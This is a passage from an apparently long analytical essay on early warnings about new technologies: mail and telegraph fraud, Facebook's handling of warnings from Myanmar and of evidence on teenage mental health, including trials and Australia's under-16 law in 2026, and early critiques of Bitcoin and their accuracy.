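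Wiretappers could send false messages as well as listen in. In 1899 a plot to send false cotton prices by wiretap set off a panic in New Orleans, according to Spybusters. The code of 1845 shows that someone had foreseen eavesdropping, but it doesn't show that anyone had foreseen false prices. Foreseeing those would have required imagining a market that depended on the telegraph.

In Publishers Weekly's *Down to the Wire* (2021), Hochman describes bursts of alarm about wiretapping followed by long periods of complacency, and says that the intrusions on people's rights tended to happen in the quiet periods. If so, a count of newspaper stories about wiretapping would be a poor guide to how common it was.

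### Swindles by post

The post was much older than the telegraph, but in the 1860s American swindlers found a way to use it for fraud on a large scale. A firm in New York would collect the names of people in country districts and send them circulars for a lottery or a "gift enterprise" that promised prizes. People sent money and got nothing. If they complained, the firm said that the money had never arrived or that it had already posted the prize, so many victims blamed the Post Office.

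Joseph Ware, the Post Office Department's solicitor, described the scheme in a letter of February 1866. Abrams (2021), in *Uncovering the Legislative Histories of the Early Mail Fraud Statutes*, shows how the letter fits into the origins of the federal law against mail fraud. Ware wrote that without the mails the swindlers would have to pay for newspaper advertisements, which cost more and might expose them to state law. Even then, hardly any state made it a crime to take money for a promise and not keep it. In this early warning, Ware was reporting harm already under way, and he enclosed a draft law to deal with it.

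In 1868 Congress banned mailing circulars about lotteries and similar schemes, but removed the penalty before passing the bill. Postal workers were also reluctant to stop suspicious letters because an 1836 law punished them harshly for detaining mail unlawfully, according to the U.S. Postal Inspection Service's *History of the Mail Fraud Statute*.

A committee that included Ware pressed for stronger action in 1870. That December John Farnsworth, who chaired the House committee on the post office, told Congress about circulars that offered counterfeit money for sale. Buyers might receive a box of sawdust instead. In June 1872, more than six years after Ware's letter, Congress made it a crime to use the mails to carry out "any scheme or artifice to defraud". Offenders faced a fine of up to $500 and up to 18 months in prison.

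Historians disagree about why the 1872 mail fraud law contains so much language about "misusing the post-office establishment". Rakoff (1980), in *The Federal Mail Fraud Statute (Part I)*, suspected that the drafters were trying to stop courts from striking the law down, since ordinary fraud was a matter for the states. Abrams thinks they wanted to protect the Post Office. Ware's letter supports this view, describing hundreds of complaints, clerks overloaded with answering them, and officials wrongly accused of theft. But the letter was written four years before the law and doesn't prove what the drafters were thinking. Abrams admits that any part Ware played in writing the provision is speculation.

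Unlike the British rules on money orders, the 1872 law could be applied to frauds that legislators had not foreseen. Rakoff describes how prosecutors used it against frauds involving shares, land and insurance, often before legislators had passed more specific laws. The power to punish fraud did not always prevent it, however. The sawdust swindle, which Farnsworth had described before the law passed, became the most common fraud of the period, according to the U.S. Postal Inspection Service's *The Ages of Fraud Part 1*. In 1889 Congress amended the law to cover the swindle explicitly. Victims rarely went to the authorities, because they had been trying to buy counterfeit money and feared prosecution themselves.

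### Why novelty helps some deceivers

*The Enduring Dilemmas of Antifraud Regulation*, the opening chapter of Balleisen's history of American business fraud, argues that openness to innovation has always meant openness to "creative deception". A Jotwell review of the book explains that many frauds are built around something that really is promising, and that when nobody yet knows what a new product can do, it is hard to tell an over-optimistic seller from a dishonest one. New markets also attract swindlers and make them harder to recognise and track.

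The law added to the difficulty. To prove fraud under the common law, an accuser had to show that the seller had knowingly lied about an existing fact. A false prediction did not count. This helps promoters of new technology, because much of what they say is about the future. Ware had run into a similar problem with prizes that never arrived.

Even when officials had the power to act, they could find it hard to tell fraud from legitimate business. In December 1894 the US Post Office issued a fraud order against Richard Sears's mail-order firm, which meant returning its mail to the senders, stamped as fraudulent. Sears got the order lifted, and the company, Sears, Roebuck, grew enormously over the following decades.

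Balleisen's argument applies to promoters and sellers, and the book largely leaves out con artists and employees who steal from their employers. The telegraph forgers, who were postal employees, did not benefit from novelty in the same way. They had to learn from experience which forms to copy and when a supervisor would look at them. We might therefore expect promoters to commit fraud while a technology is new and poorly understood, and insiders to do so once they know its weaknesses. The sources here are too few to test this properly, but it would help explain why a first year with little fraud is weak evidence about later years.

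### What the files leave out

Archives are especially useful because people wrote the documents before they knew the outcome. Phillips wrote his memo in September 1892, so the fraud of October 1894 can't have influenced it. From the replies, we also learn that other officials read the warning and why they rejected it, which we could not learn from a court case. Many cases never reached court. Between 1899 and 1907, the British Post Office dismissed 210 to 269 employees a year for dishonesty of all kinds but prosecuted only 72 to 116.

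The files are a much less reliable measure of how much fraud there was. The Post Office caught the 1894 group only when it checked its accounts, and solved the 1895 case because a telegraphist whom the gang had tried to recruit reported it. The absence of recorded fraud before November 1891 could therefore mean that nobody tried it or that nobody was caught. The low figures after October 1896 are more convincing, because paying offices then had to send in each paid order the same day so that officials could check its serial number.

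Even a complete list of frauds would not give the rate per order without a count of all orders sent. American postal inspectors carried out 6,249 fraud investigations in 1937 and obtained 638 convictions, according to the U.S. Postal Inspection Service, but these figures are also hard to interpret because more inspectors would probably have found more fraud.

The records may also reflect the interests of the people who kept them. Churchill (2016), in *Security and Visions of the Criminal*, studied the scrapbooks of Chubb, a British maker of locks and safes. The company mostly saved crime reports that involved particular security devices, so Churchill does not use them to estimate how common such crimes were. Security firms also had a commercial interest in portraying burglars as highly skilled, because that gave customers a reason to buy expensive locks. The Post Office's investigators had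 nothing to sell, but their job was to detect fraud, so we should expect them to have taken the threat more seriously than the branches that had to keep customers happy.

The biggest gap in this evidence is the lack of records on technologies that caused no scandal. One of Dickinson's main sources is a Post Office file on forged telegraph orders and the safeguards against them, and nobody would have opened such a file if there had been no forgeries. Cases without scandal appear only in passing. In March 1898 a British official who had visited Germany reported that its telegraph money orders had suffered no frauds by fictitious telegrams. German clerks could pay only the named recipient or an authorised representative, and were liable if they paid the wrong person. These rules may have prevented fraud, or there may have been frauds that the German authorities had not yet found.

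## Social media: warnings in company records, and harm tested in experiments

Historians of the Post Office can read a warning and its reply in the same file, but Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and was called Facebook until 2021, has never opened its files that way. Most of what outsiders know about warnings to the company comes from the people who gave them, from journalists, and from documents that employees leaked or lawyers obtained for lawsuits.

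The evidence on two of these warnings is very different. From 2012, activists in Myanmar told Facebook that people were using it to stir up violence against Muslims. The evidence on this warning of misuse is mostly dated records of meetings, emails and staffing figures. Other critics said that social media was damaging the mental health of teenagers who used it as its makers intended. Researchers have tested this claim with surveys and experiments, and juries heard it in 2026.

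### The warnings from Myanmar

In 2012 only 1.1% of Myanmar's population used the internet. The government opened the phone market to foreign companies the next year, and the price of a SIM card fell from more than $200 to as little as $2. By 2016 nearly half the population had a mobile subscription. Phone companies let customers use Facebook without paying for data, and many people used no other site, according to Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018).

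The country is mostly Buddhist, and the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in the western state of Rakhine, were already in danger. Riots in June 2012 killed at least 80 people. Clashes that year displaced 140,000, most of them Muslims.

The table draws on the Reuters investigation and on *Facebook and the Rohingya Crisis* (2022), in which Myanmar digital rights activists look back on their dealings with the company.

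| Date | Who gave the warning | Who received it | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2012 and October 2013 | Htaike Htaike Aung, co-founder of the Myanmar technology group MIDO, at conferences in Baku and Bali | Policy executives, including the director of global public policy | Did not answer follow-up emails |
| November 2013 | Aela Callan, an Australian filmmaker studying at Stanford University | Elliot Schrage, vice president of communications and public policy | Schrage referred Callan to other staff |
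| Early 2014 | Callan and Aung, on a visit to headquarters, and the researcher Matt Schissler, in a March presentation and later calls | Mainly the "compassion team", which worked on bullying | Translated its reporting tool into Burmese by the end of the year |
| July 2014 | The Myanmar government, through a consultant, after riots in Mandalay | Facebook officials | Promised to check false news that the government reported by email |
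| March 2015 | Schissler, in a talk at headquarters | More than a dozen employees | Published translated rules and videos about online behaviour |
| May 2015 | David Madden, founder of the Yangon technology hub Phandeeyar, in another talk | About a dozen employees in the room, including the policy official Mia Garlick, and others by video | Had about four Burmese-speaking reviewers by the end of the year |
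| 9 September 2017 | Victoire Rio of Phandeeyar, by email | Facebook staff, and eventually Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive | Barely replied |

The warnings became more specific over time. Callan spoke about hate speech and false reports in general. In 2014 Schissler and other activists sent Facebook specific pages, including one whose Burmese title contained a promise to "genocide all of the Muslims". Facebook removed that page. At the March 2015 talk, an employee asked Schissler whether a genocide against the Rohingya was possible, and Schissler said yes. Rio's 2017 email was about one message campaign that was already spreading and that Rio thought could set off violence across the country.

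The two accounts differ about what happened after Callan's meeting. The activists say Schrage passed Callan to the compassion team. Emails that Reuters saw show that Schrage named internet.org, Facebook's project to bring the internet to poorer countries, and two officials, one of whom worked with civil-society groups. Both accounts may be true, since one of those officials could have introduced Callan to the compassion team. Callan complained that nobody on Schrage's list could deal with the actual problem.

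The activists compiled their list of warnings years after the violence and had no reason to include any that turned out to be vague or wrong. The Reuters account is stronger evidence because its reporters checked parts of it against messages from the time. Facebook also accepted the main point when Garlick told Reuters that the company had been "too slow to respond to the concerns raised by civil society".

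### A reporting tool with almost nobody to read the reports

In 2014 Facebook had one reviewer who could read Burmese, a contractor in Dublin. A second started in early 2015, and by the end of that year there were about four for 7.3 million active users. In Manila, where a contractor handled much of the region's content, staff who spoke only English reviewed posts from Myanmar. One former reviewer told Reuters that when they couldn't understand a post, they said so and left it to Facebook.

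The new reporting tool therefore did little good. One activist reported a photograph of an aid worker in Rakhine that carried the caption "a traitor to the nation". Facebook replied that the photo broke no rules. After six weeks of complaints, an employee explained that the activist had reported the photo but not the words above it. By then users had shared the post 229 times.

Facebook and the activists also disagreed about what was wrong. *Facebook and the Rohingya Crisis* describes company staff blaming users for lacking digital literacy and not reporting enough. The activists kept answering that organised groups with political aims were behind much of the material, above all the Buddhist nationalist movement Ma Ba Tha, which used Facebook to recruit, raise money and campaign for laws restricting interfaith marriage. Facebook did respond to the warnings, but mostly to the milder problem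 of naive users. Translated rules and awareness videos might help those users, but they wouldn't stop a movement that was spreading hatred on purpose.

In 2016 Facebook introduced a publishing programme and a free basic internet service in Myanmar. The activists say nobody consulted them about the risks. They went on passing dangerous posts to the company, which removed the copies they sent but left the duplicates up. In June 2017 a Facebook manager told them that staff reviewed user reports within six hours on average. The activists' own records later showed a median of about 48 hours.

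### How much of the violence came from Facebook

In August 2017, after Rohingya militants attacked police posts, Myanmar's army began a campaign that drove some 700,000 Rohingya out of the country. United Nations investigators accused the army of mass killing, rape and arson, which the government denied.

The UN's fact-finding mission on Myanmar reported in 2018 that Facebook had been "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" and that the company had responded slowly and ineffectively. The mission did not say how much violence this had caused, and called for an independent and thorough examination of that question. Facebook had hired the consultancy BSR to assess its effect on human rights in Myanmar. When Facebook published BSR's report that November, it agreed that it had not done enough to prevent people from using the platform "to foment division and incite offline violence".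 BSR also wrote that Facebook could not fix Myanmar's human rights problems by itself.

Neither inquiry tried to estimate how many attacks would have happened without Facebook. In December 2021 Rohingya refugees sued the company in California for more than $150 billion, arguing that its algorithms had spread hatred to increase use of the platform. A federal judge dismissed the case before trial, so no jury heard the evidence on what caused the attacks.

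There is good evidence of misuse. The New York Times reported in October 2018 that hundreds of military personnel had secretly run pages about pop stars and other popular subjects and used them to spread propaganda against the Rohingya. In August 2018, Reuters found more than 1,000 posts, comments and images attacking the Rohingya or other Muslims, some of them six years old. This shows how poor the moderation was, but we can't tell from the posts how many people read them or what those people then did.

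The riots of 2012 killed dozens of people and displaced many thousands when almost nobody in Myanmar was online, which is the main reason to doubt that Facebook was necessary for the violence. The activists reply that rumours on Facebook set off several of the riots of 2012 and 2013. This is possible, because a few people with phones can start a rumour that others pass on by word of mouth. The link is clearest in Mandalay in July 2014, where two men died in fighting after a false story that a Muslim man had raped a Buddhist woman spread on Facebook and elsewhere. The government briefly blocked Facebook.

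Müller and Schwarz (2021), in *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, measured this kind of effect in Germany by comparing towns with more and fewer Facebook users. In weeks when anti-refugee posts surged, attacks on refugees rose more in the towns with more users. This link largely disappeared during local internet outages. The inquiries into Myanmar had no comparable evidence, and an army operation is less likely to depend on public mood than an attack by a few neighbours.

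The activists were still right that organised groups were using Facebook to spread hatred of Muslims and that serious violence could follow. Both happened on a terrible scale, and senior people at the company had heard the warning years beforehand. Nobody can tell from the record how many people would have lived if Facebook had hired 100 Burmese speakers in 2014.

Facebook did eventually hire many more reviewers. By June 2018 its main contractor had about 60 people reviewing content from Myanmar's 18 million users, and Facebook later banned military leaders and Ma Ba Tha. Zuckerberg at first said the company's systems had succeeded in September 2017 by catching inflammatory messages. Phandeeyar and five other Myanmar groups replied in an open letter, "We believe your system, in this case, was us," and Zuckerberg apologised.

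### Teenagers: early critics and Facebook's own research

Critics of social media's effect on the young began speaking up at about the same time, but they did not all predict the same harm. In February 2009 Susan Greenfield, a British neuroscientist, told the House of Lords that social networking sites might leave a generation with short attention spans and less empathy. O'Keeffe and Clarke-Pearson (2011), in the American Academy of Pediatrics report *The Impact of Social Media on Children, Adolescents, and Families*, described "Facebook depression", which researchers had proposed as a risk for teenagers who spent a lot of time on the site. The psychologist Jean Twenge (2017), in *Have Smartphones Destroyed a Generation?*, linked a rise in teenage depression after about 2012 to the spread of smartphones. A rise in depression would support the paediatricians and Twenge, but has no bearing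 on Greenfield's claim about empathy.

In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal published internal Facebook research that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied before leaving the company. One slide read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Another gave the underlying figure: 32% of teenage girls who already felt bad about their bodies said Instagram made them feel worse.

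Facebook pointed out that the first slide left out the condition, which made the finding sound as if it applied to all teenage girls. It also said that some of the research had involved only 40 teenagers. In one survey covering 12 problems, it said, girls who struggled with a problem more often said Instagram helped than that it hurt, for every problem except body image.

Both sides relied on teenagers' opinions about why they felt as they did, which are weak evidence of cause. A girl may blame Instagram for a feeling she would have had anyway, or fail to notice an effect that built up over years. The documents are much better evidence of what the company knew. By 2019 its researchers were telling colleagues that the product harmed some of its young users, while executives were publicly stressing its benefits.

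In 2020, Facebook also ran an experiment with the survey firm Nielsen to see what happened when people stopped using Facebook for a week, according to a court filing by American school districts that became public in November 2025. The participants reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Facebook ended the project, and staff wrote that negative media coverage had influenced the participants. Meta has since said it stopped because the method was flawed.

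That objection is reasonable, even though it suited the company. People know whether they have given up Facebook, and those who have read that the site is bad for them may report feeling better because they expect to. Academic experiments have the same weakness.

### What happens when people log off

Most of the good experiments have studied adults. Hunt, Marx and colleagues limited students' daily time on social media in *No More FOMO* (2018), as did Thai, Davis and colleagues in *Reducing Social Media Use Improves Appearance and Weight Esteem in Youth With Emotional Distress* (2024). The economist Hunt Allcott and two larger teams paid people to deactivate their accounts, and published the results in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020) and *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025).

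| Experiment | Participants | Change in use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt and colleagues, 2018 | 143 American undergraduates | 10 minutes a day each on Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat, for three weeks | Less loneliness and depression |
| Allcott and colleagues, 2020 | 2,743 recruits, of whom about three-fifths would deactivate for $102 or less and entered the main comparison | Off Facebook for four weeks | Wellbeing up by 0.09 standard deviations |
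| Thai and colleagues, 2024 | 220 students aged 17 to 25 with symptoms of anxiety or depression | One hour a day on social media, for three weeks | Felt somewhat better about their appearance and weight |
| Allcott and colleagues, 2025 (Facebook) | 19,857 users | Off Facebook for six weeks | Emotional state up by 0.060 standard deviations |
| Allcott and colleagues, 2025 (Instagram) | 15,585 users | Off Instagram for six weeks | Emotional state up by 0.041 standard deviations |

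A standard deviation measures how much people differ from one another. A gain of 0.06 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the population to just above 52% of it, which few people would notice in themselves. It could still matter across a large population. Imagine that 10% of teenagers are unhappy enough to need help and that moods follow a bell curve. If everyone's mood worsened by 0.06 standard deviations, that share would rise to about 11.1%, or 11,000 more teenagers in every million.

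In the 2025 study, the comparison group also left the platform, but only for the first week, so the results measure the benefit of staying away for longer. Women under 25 gained most from leaving Instagram, while the gain from leaving Facebook came mainly from people over 35. The researchers did not plan these comparisons in advance and describe them as exploratory, but the result for young women fits the company's internal findings. So does the small study by Thai and colleagues, which tested body image directly in people only slightly older than the girls Facebook had surveyed.

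None of this evidence shows what years of use do to a 13-year-old. An experiment of a few weeks also misses any harm that builds up or fades slowly. In addition, each participant left while their friends stayed. A teenager who quits alone may miss invitations and jokes, and that loss would be smaller if the whole class quit together. The benefit of everyone quitting could therefore be larger than the experiments suggest.

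In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) came closer to measuring the effect on a whole group. Facebook opened to one American college after another between 2004 and 2006, so they compared the change in students' mental health after it arrived with the trend at colleges that didn't have it yet. Mental health worsened by about 0.085 standard deviations relative to that trend, and students' answers suggested that comparing themselves unfavourably with others was part of the reason. This is some of the strongest evidence against Facebook, but it concerns college students using an early version of the site, before smartphones and Instagram.

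### The dispute over small correlations

Surveys have reached far more teenagers than experiments have. Orben and Przybylski (2019), in *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use*, analysed answers from 355,358 adolescents in Britain and the United States. Researchers can combine survey questions in thousands of defensible ways, so they tested a very large number of these combinations instead of choosing one. Technology use explained at most 0.4% of the differences in wellbeing, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.06 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Wearing glasses had a stronger negative association with wellbeing than technology use did.

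Twenge and the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt object that this average hides the group most at risk because it combines girls with boys, and social media with television and games. For girls and social media alone, they find correlations of roughly 0.15 to 0.20. A correlation of 0.20 corresponds to 4% of the differences, ten times Orben and Przybylski's upper figure. The two sides therefore disagree less about the data than about which groups and activities to analyze. The narrower analysis is the right one for testing the warning about social media and girls.

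Neither correlation shows which came first. Unhappiness may lead teenagers to spend more time online. *Windows of developmental sensitivity to social media* (Orben, Przybylski and colleagues, 2022) followed the same people over time, which helps a little. Among British girls aged 11 to 13 and boys aged 14 to 15, those who used more social media than expected were somewhat less satisfied with life a year later. Lower satisfaction also predicted more use the following year, so the influence may run in both directions.

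Haidt is often presented as the opposite of Orben, who has also described a recurring cycle of technology panics. Official bodies have split in much the same way. In May 2023 the US Surgeon General warned that nobody had shown social media to be safe enough for children. That December the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded that research had not shown that social media changes adolescent health across the population. Both can be correct, because the Surgeon General was asking for proof of safety and the National Academies for proof of harm.

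### The trials of 2026

Courts have to rule even when researchers disagree. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, negligent in a case brought by K.G.M., a 20-year-old woman. She said the design of Instagram and YouTube had addicted her as a child and led to depression and suicidal thoughts. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages, and Meta is to pay about 70%, according to SFist (2026).

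Meta replied that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app", and Google said that YouTube is not a social media site, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that the judge refused to overturn the verdict in June. Meta is appealing.

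A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking the state's consumer protection law. Newsday (2026) reports that the jurors found Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and hidden what it knew about sexual exploitation on its platforms. The state relied on investigators who posed as children online and recorded the sexual approaches they received, according to CBS News (2026). Adults who approach children this way are misusing the platform, so much of the New Mexico case concerned a different harm from the one K.G.M. described.

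The Los Angeles case was a "bellwether", a test case that lawyers use to estimate what similar claims are worth. More than 3,000 such claims were pending in California courts and at least 3,000 more in federal courts, according to *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (Bansal, 2026). By early November, K.G.M.'s was still the only addiction test case to have reached a verdict. The companies settled the next ones, including the first federal case by a school district. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a campaign group, says the defendants had picked that case to go first.

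Meta's largest settlement came on 26 August, eight days into a federal trial brought by state attorneys general. Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Unless the judge rejects the deal, most teenagers will face a combined limit of two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram and will lose access between midnight and 6 a.m., according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Texas negotiated a separate deal worth more than $1 billion. Meta still denies wrongdoing, according to Fortune (2026).

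These sums are a poor guide to how much harm social media does. A civil jury decides whether a company probably contributed to one person's injuries, and K.G.M.'s jury could have been right about her even if the average effect on teenagers were zero. Companies also settle cases they might win. One law professor told Bansal that the defendants had decent arguments about causes but feared presenting them to a jury that disliked the companies. Another, Eric Goldman of Santa Clara University, pointed out that test cases are a kind of sample, which stops being informative when defendants can remove cases from it.

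The documents may be the trials' more lasting contribution to the evidence. Lawyers can force a company to hand over research it would never have published, as they did with the 2020 experiment. Settling before trial can keep such material out of public view.

### Australia's minimum age

On 10 December 2025 Australia began requiring the largest social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts. Companies can be fined up to 49.5 million Australian dollars, but children and parents face no penalty. If the law removed a whole age group from these platforms at once, it would come much closer than any deactivation study to testing the warning about teenagers.

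So far it has removed too few of them. In *Early days, early insights* (2026), eSafety, the regulator that enforces the law, followed 803 children aged 10 to 15 from just before the start date to March and April 2026.

| Children aged 10 to 15 | Before the law | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
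| Said most children their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Said children without it are missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |

Half of the children who still had accounts said the platform had never asked them to confirm their age. Sleep, self-esteem, distress and wellbeing did not change. This gives little support to either critics or defenders of social media, because use fell by only 4.4 percentage points. If every child who stopped had gained 0.06 standard deviations, the average for all children would have risen by less than 0.003 standard deviations, which is too small a change for a survey of 803 children to detect.

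eSafety itself says that it is too early to judge the law's effect, because the conditions for change do not yet exist. It also had no comparison group of children whom the law did not cover. Children did more homework after the law took effect, for example, but the first survey had run into the summer holidays.

Changes in what children believed about their classmates may prove more important, since a child who thinks fewer friends are online has less to lose by leaving. eSafety thinks public discussion may have contributed more to these changes than the removal of accounts did. As an unwelcome side effect, the share of parents who did not know that their child had used social media in the past month rose from 23.3% to 33.3%.

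Other studies also found little change in use. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) describes research led by the University of Newcastle in Australia that followed 408 adolescents and found more than 85% of those under 16 still on restricted platforms after three months. Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026) reports a July 2026 survey of 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15, which found that 57 had lost an account but 105 had kept or created at least one.

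Official announcements sounded more positive. In June eSafety said that account ownership among under-16s had fallen from 49.7% to 31.3% and that platforms had restricted more than five million accounts (The Star, *Australia reports early success as under-16 social media accounts fall 37%*, 2026). The number of restricted accounts can rise without much change in use, because one child may have several accounts and can open new ones.

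By May 2026 eSafety had not fined any platform, according to The Nightly's *No tech platforms fined under Aussie under-16 social media ban*. Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026) reports that eSafety was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and that in June the government announced plans to double the maximum fine.

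The broad warning that social media has damaged the mental health of a generation is still undecided. The experiments on adults and the college study mostly point towards harm, and a small average effect could hide a large one in some teenagers, so the warning can't be called a false alarm. The narrower warning that Instagram makes some girls feel worse about their bodies has better support, both from the company's own surveys and from experiments on young women, but the size of that effect in girls of 13 or 14 is unknown.

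eSafety plans further surveys 12 and 24 months after the law began and will also use tracking data from children's phones. Whether these can settle the matter depends mostly on enforcement. If four in five children are still using the platforms in 2027, the results will mainly describe a law that platforms did not carry out.

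## Cryptocurrency: early objections and what transaction records show

Outsiders learned what Facebook knew about its users only through leaks and lawsuits, but anyone can download a record of every payment made in Bitcoin and most other cryptocurrencies. Each entry in this public ledger, called a blockchain, gives an amount, a time and the addresses that sent and received the money. An address works like an account number with no name attached. Investigators start from an address they can identify, such as the one in a ransom demand, and follow the payments from there. When a single payment draws on several addresses, they can usually infer that one person controls them all. But the ledger doesn't show what a payment was for, and some fraud never appears on it. Exchanges, the businesses where people swap cryptocurrency for ordinary money, usually hold their customers' coins and record trades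 in a private database, so their owners can cheat customers without leaving any obvious trace on the ledger.

Critics warned that cryptocurrency would break down, that it would prove worthless, that criminals would use it, and that swindlers would use it to defraud investors. Some of these warnings proved much more accurate than others.

### Replies to Nakamoto

Nakamoto announced Bitcoin's design to a mailing list of cryptographers on 31 October 2008, in *Bitcoin P2P e-cash paper*. Computers on the network, now called miners, compete to solve a puzzle. The winner adds the next batch of payments to the ledger and receives new coins. The network accepts whichever version of the ledger took the most computing work, so a cheat would need more computing power than all the honest miners combined.

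James Donald (2008), who sent the first reply two days later, wrote that the world very much needed such a system but that it would not scale, because each computer would have to keep track of most past payments. Nakamoto answered that ordinary users would need only a small summary of the ledger, and that handling as many payments as Visa would take about $18 worth of bandwidth a day. Nakamoto may have been right about bandwidth, but Bitcoin's software also limits how many payments fit into each batch, and many users resisted raising the limit because they wanted ordinary computers to be able to check the ledger. In 2022 Bitcoin was handling about 3.5 payments a second, compared with about 1,700 for Visa. Donald's warning was borne out, but it concerned a technical limit, not a crime.

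A week later Donald went further, writing that the system "cannot be made to work" because paying miners with new coins would always require inflation. Nakamoto suggested paying them with transaction fees instead. Bitcoin has run for almost 18 years, so the prediction has failed so far, but the hardest test is still to come because the reward in new coins halves about every four years and fees will have to replace it.

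John Levine, another member of the list, thought attackers would overpower the network with botnets, large groups of computers that criminals control without the owners' knowledge. Nakamoto replied that anyone who controlled a botnet that large would make more money by mining honestly. As he predicted, criminals did mine with botnets, and by 2012 the FBI had recorded botnets of hundreds of thousands of computers mining thousands of dollars' worth of bitcoin a day. This mining helped keep the ledger secure, but the victims paid for the electricity. Nobody has rewritten Bitcoin's ledger as Levine feared, though attackers have rewritten the ledgers of smaller currencies such as Ethereum Classic.

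Ray Dillinger predicted that bitcoins would be worthless. Nobody needed them to pay taxes, and he expected the supply to grow by about 35% a year as computers got faster, so people would avoid holding them. Nakamoto pointed out that the puzzle computers solve to create bitcoins would get harder as computers improved, keeping the supply on a fixed schedule. Dillinger was wrong about the price. One bitcoin cost more than $390 in November 2013, and all bitcoins together were worth $668 billion when Trozze, Kamps and colleagues (2022) wrote *Cryptocurrencies and future financial crime*.

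On 17 January 2009, two weeks after Bitcoin began running, Thornburg (2009) warned in *Bitcoin v0.1 released* that it could be used for crime. Thornburg imagined a botnet of a million machines, each sending 10 cents to a random machine in another botnet abroad, which would move $100,000 in a way that seemed very hard to trace. Thornburg also thought that small payments from infected computers would make malicious software more profitable, and that no major government was likely to allow Bitcoin to operate on a large scale in its existing form.

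Hal Finney (2009), an early supporter of Bitcoin, called the point about laundering valid. He replied that Bitcoin had no company for a government to shut down, and that it could perhaps run less anonymously. The lack of a company was a good answer to the forecast about governments, but it made the crime problem look worse.

Criminals later laundered money with Bitcoin and profited from malicious software, but not in the way Thornburg described. The limit Donald had complained about made Thornburg's scheme impractical. At 3.5 payments a second, a million payments of 10 cents would occupy the whole network for more than three days.

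None of these early critics warned that people would hand their coins to businesses that then lost or stole them. Donald did expect something like banks to emerge to handle small payments, and proposed calling them "binks", but saw government interference as the danger.

### The FBI's forecast and the SEC's alert

In April 2012 the FBI wrote an assessment of Bitcoin for law enforcement agencies. It leaked the following month, and the FBI confirmed to reporters that it was genuine. According to the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's *Bitcoin FBI and FinCEN weigh in* (2013), the FBI had found criminals buying botnets with bitcoin, and the drug market Silk Road accepted no other payment. At the time all bitcoins together were worth only about $35 million to $44 million.

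In *Leaked FBI report points to fears of Bitcoin's expansion*, Hoffberger quotes two forecasts from the FBI's assessment. The FBI had "medium confidence" that, in the near term, criminals would treat Bitcoin as one more option alongside older digital currencies such as WebMoney, which they had "little reason to abandon". The FBI also expected that if Bitcoin became more stable and popular, it would become increasingly useful for crimes outside computing and might attract money launderers, human traffickers and terrorists.

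Accounts of the FBI's evidence differ. Digital Transactions, a trade magazine, reported that the FBI had reasoned from cases involving earlier currencies, not from Bitcoin itself. But the passage Hoffberger quotes mentions limited reports of criminals accepting bitcoin, so the FBI had probably used both kinds of evidence. Separate FBI reports from 2012 warned about extremists using Bitcoin. The FBI released them almost three years later with the analysis behind the warning blacked out, according to Brown in *Bitcoin is a potential tool for terrorists, FBI warns in 2012 report*, so outsiders cannot judge how good the reasoning was.

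The FBI also expected, with medium confidence, that investigators would eventually be able to identify many offenders, especially those who exchanged bitcoin for ordinary money. In March 2013 the US Treasury's financial crime unit, FinCEN, announced that exchanges had to follow the same rules on record-keeping and suspicious activity as other firms that transmit money. The Bitcoin Foundation, an industry group, objected that most of the people affected would be unable to comply.

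Brito (2013) made the best early defence of Bitcoin in *Beyond Silk Road*, testimony to a Senate committee that November. Bitcoin records every transaction, Brito argued, so serious criminals were more likely to choose a currency run by a company willing to lie for them. Brito compared Silk Road's drug sales, estimated at less than $200 million, with the more than $6 billion that the digital currency Liberty Reserve was believed to have laundered. This was a fair comparison of totals, but Bitcoin was still small, so a low total didn't mean that criminals made up a small share of its users.

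Brito was right about the record. In *De-anonymizing Bitcoin*, Schneier quotes an article describing how investigators trace a "peel chain", in which an offender repeatedly spends a little and sends the change to a new address. By 2017 Bitcoin had proved to be "practically the opposite of untraceable". Brito's forecast about what criminals would choose was less accurate, because ransomware gangs, who lock up a victim's files and demand payment, adopted bitcoin anyway. Traceability matters less to offenders in countries that won't arrest them.

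The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment markets, was more worried about people buying bitcoin than spending it. Its July 2013 *Investor Alert* warned of Ponzi schemes, which pay earlier investors with money from new ones. Like Balleisen, the SEC thought novelty helped swindlers because investors tend to be less sceptical of something new.

The alert accompanied the SEC's (2013) charges against Trendon Shavers, a Texan who used the name "pirateat40", for running a Ponzi scheme that promised up to 7% interest a week. At that rate, an investor who reinvested the interest would supposedly have had about 34 times the original stake after a year. Shavers's Bitcoin Savings and Trust, the largest Bitcoin Ponzi scheme of the period, had collapsed in August 2012, 11 months before the alert. In May 2014 Congress's audit office, GAO, reported that groups set up to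 coordinate federal agencies on virtual currency had not yet focused on risks to consumers.

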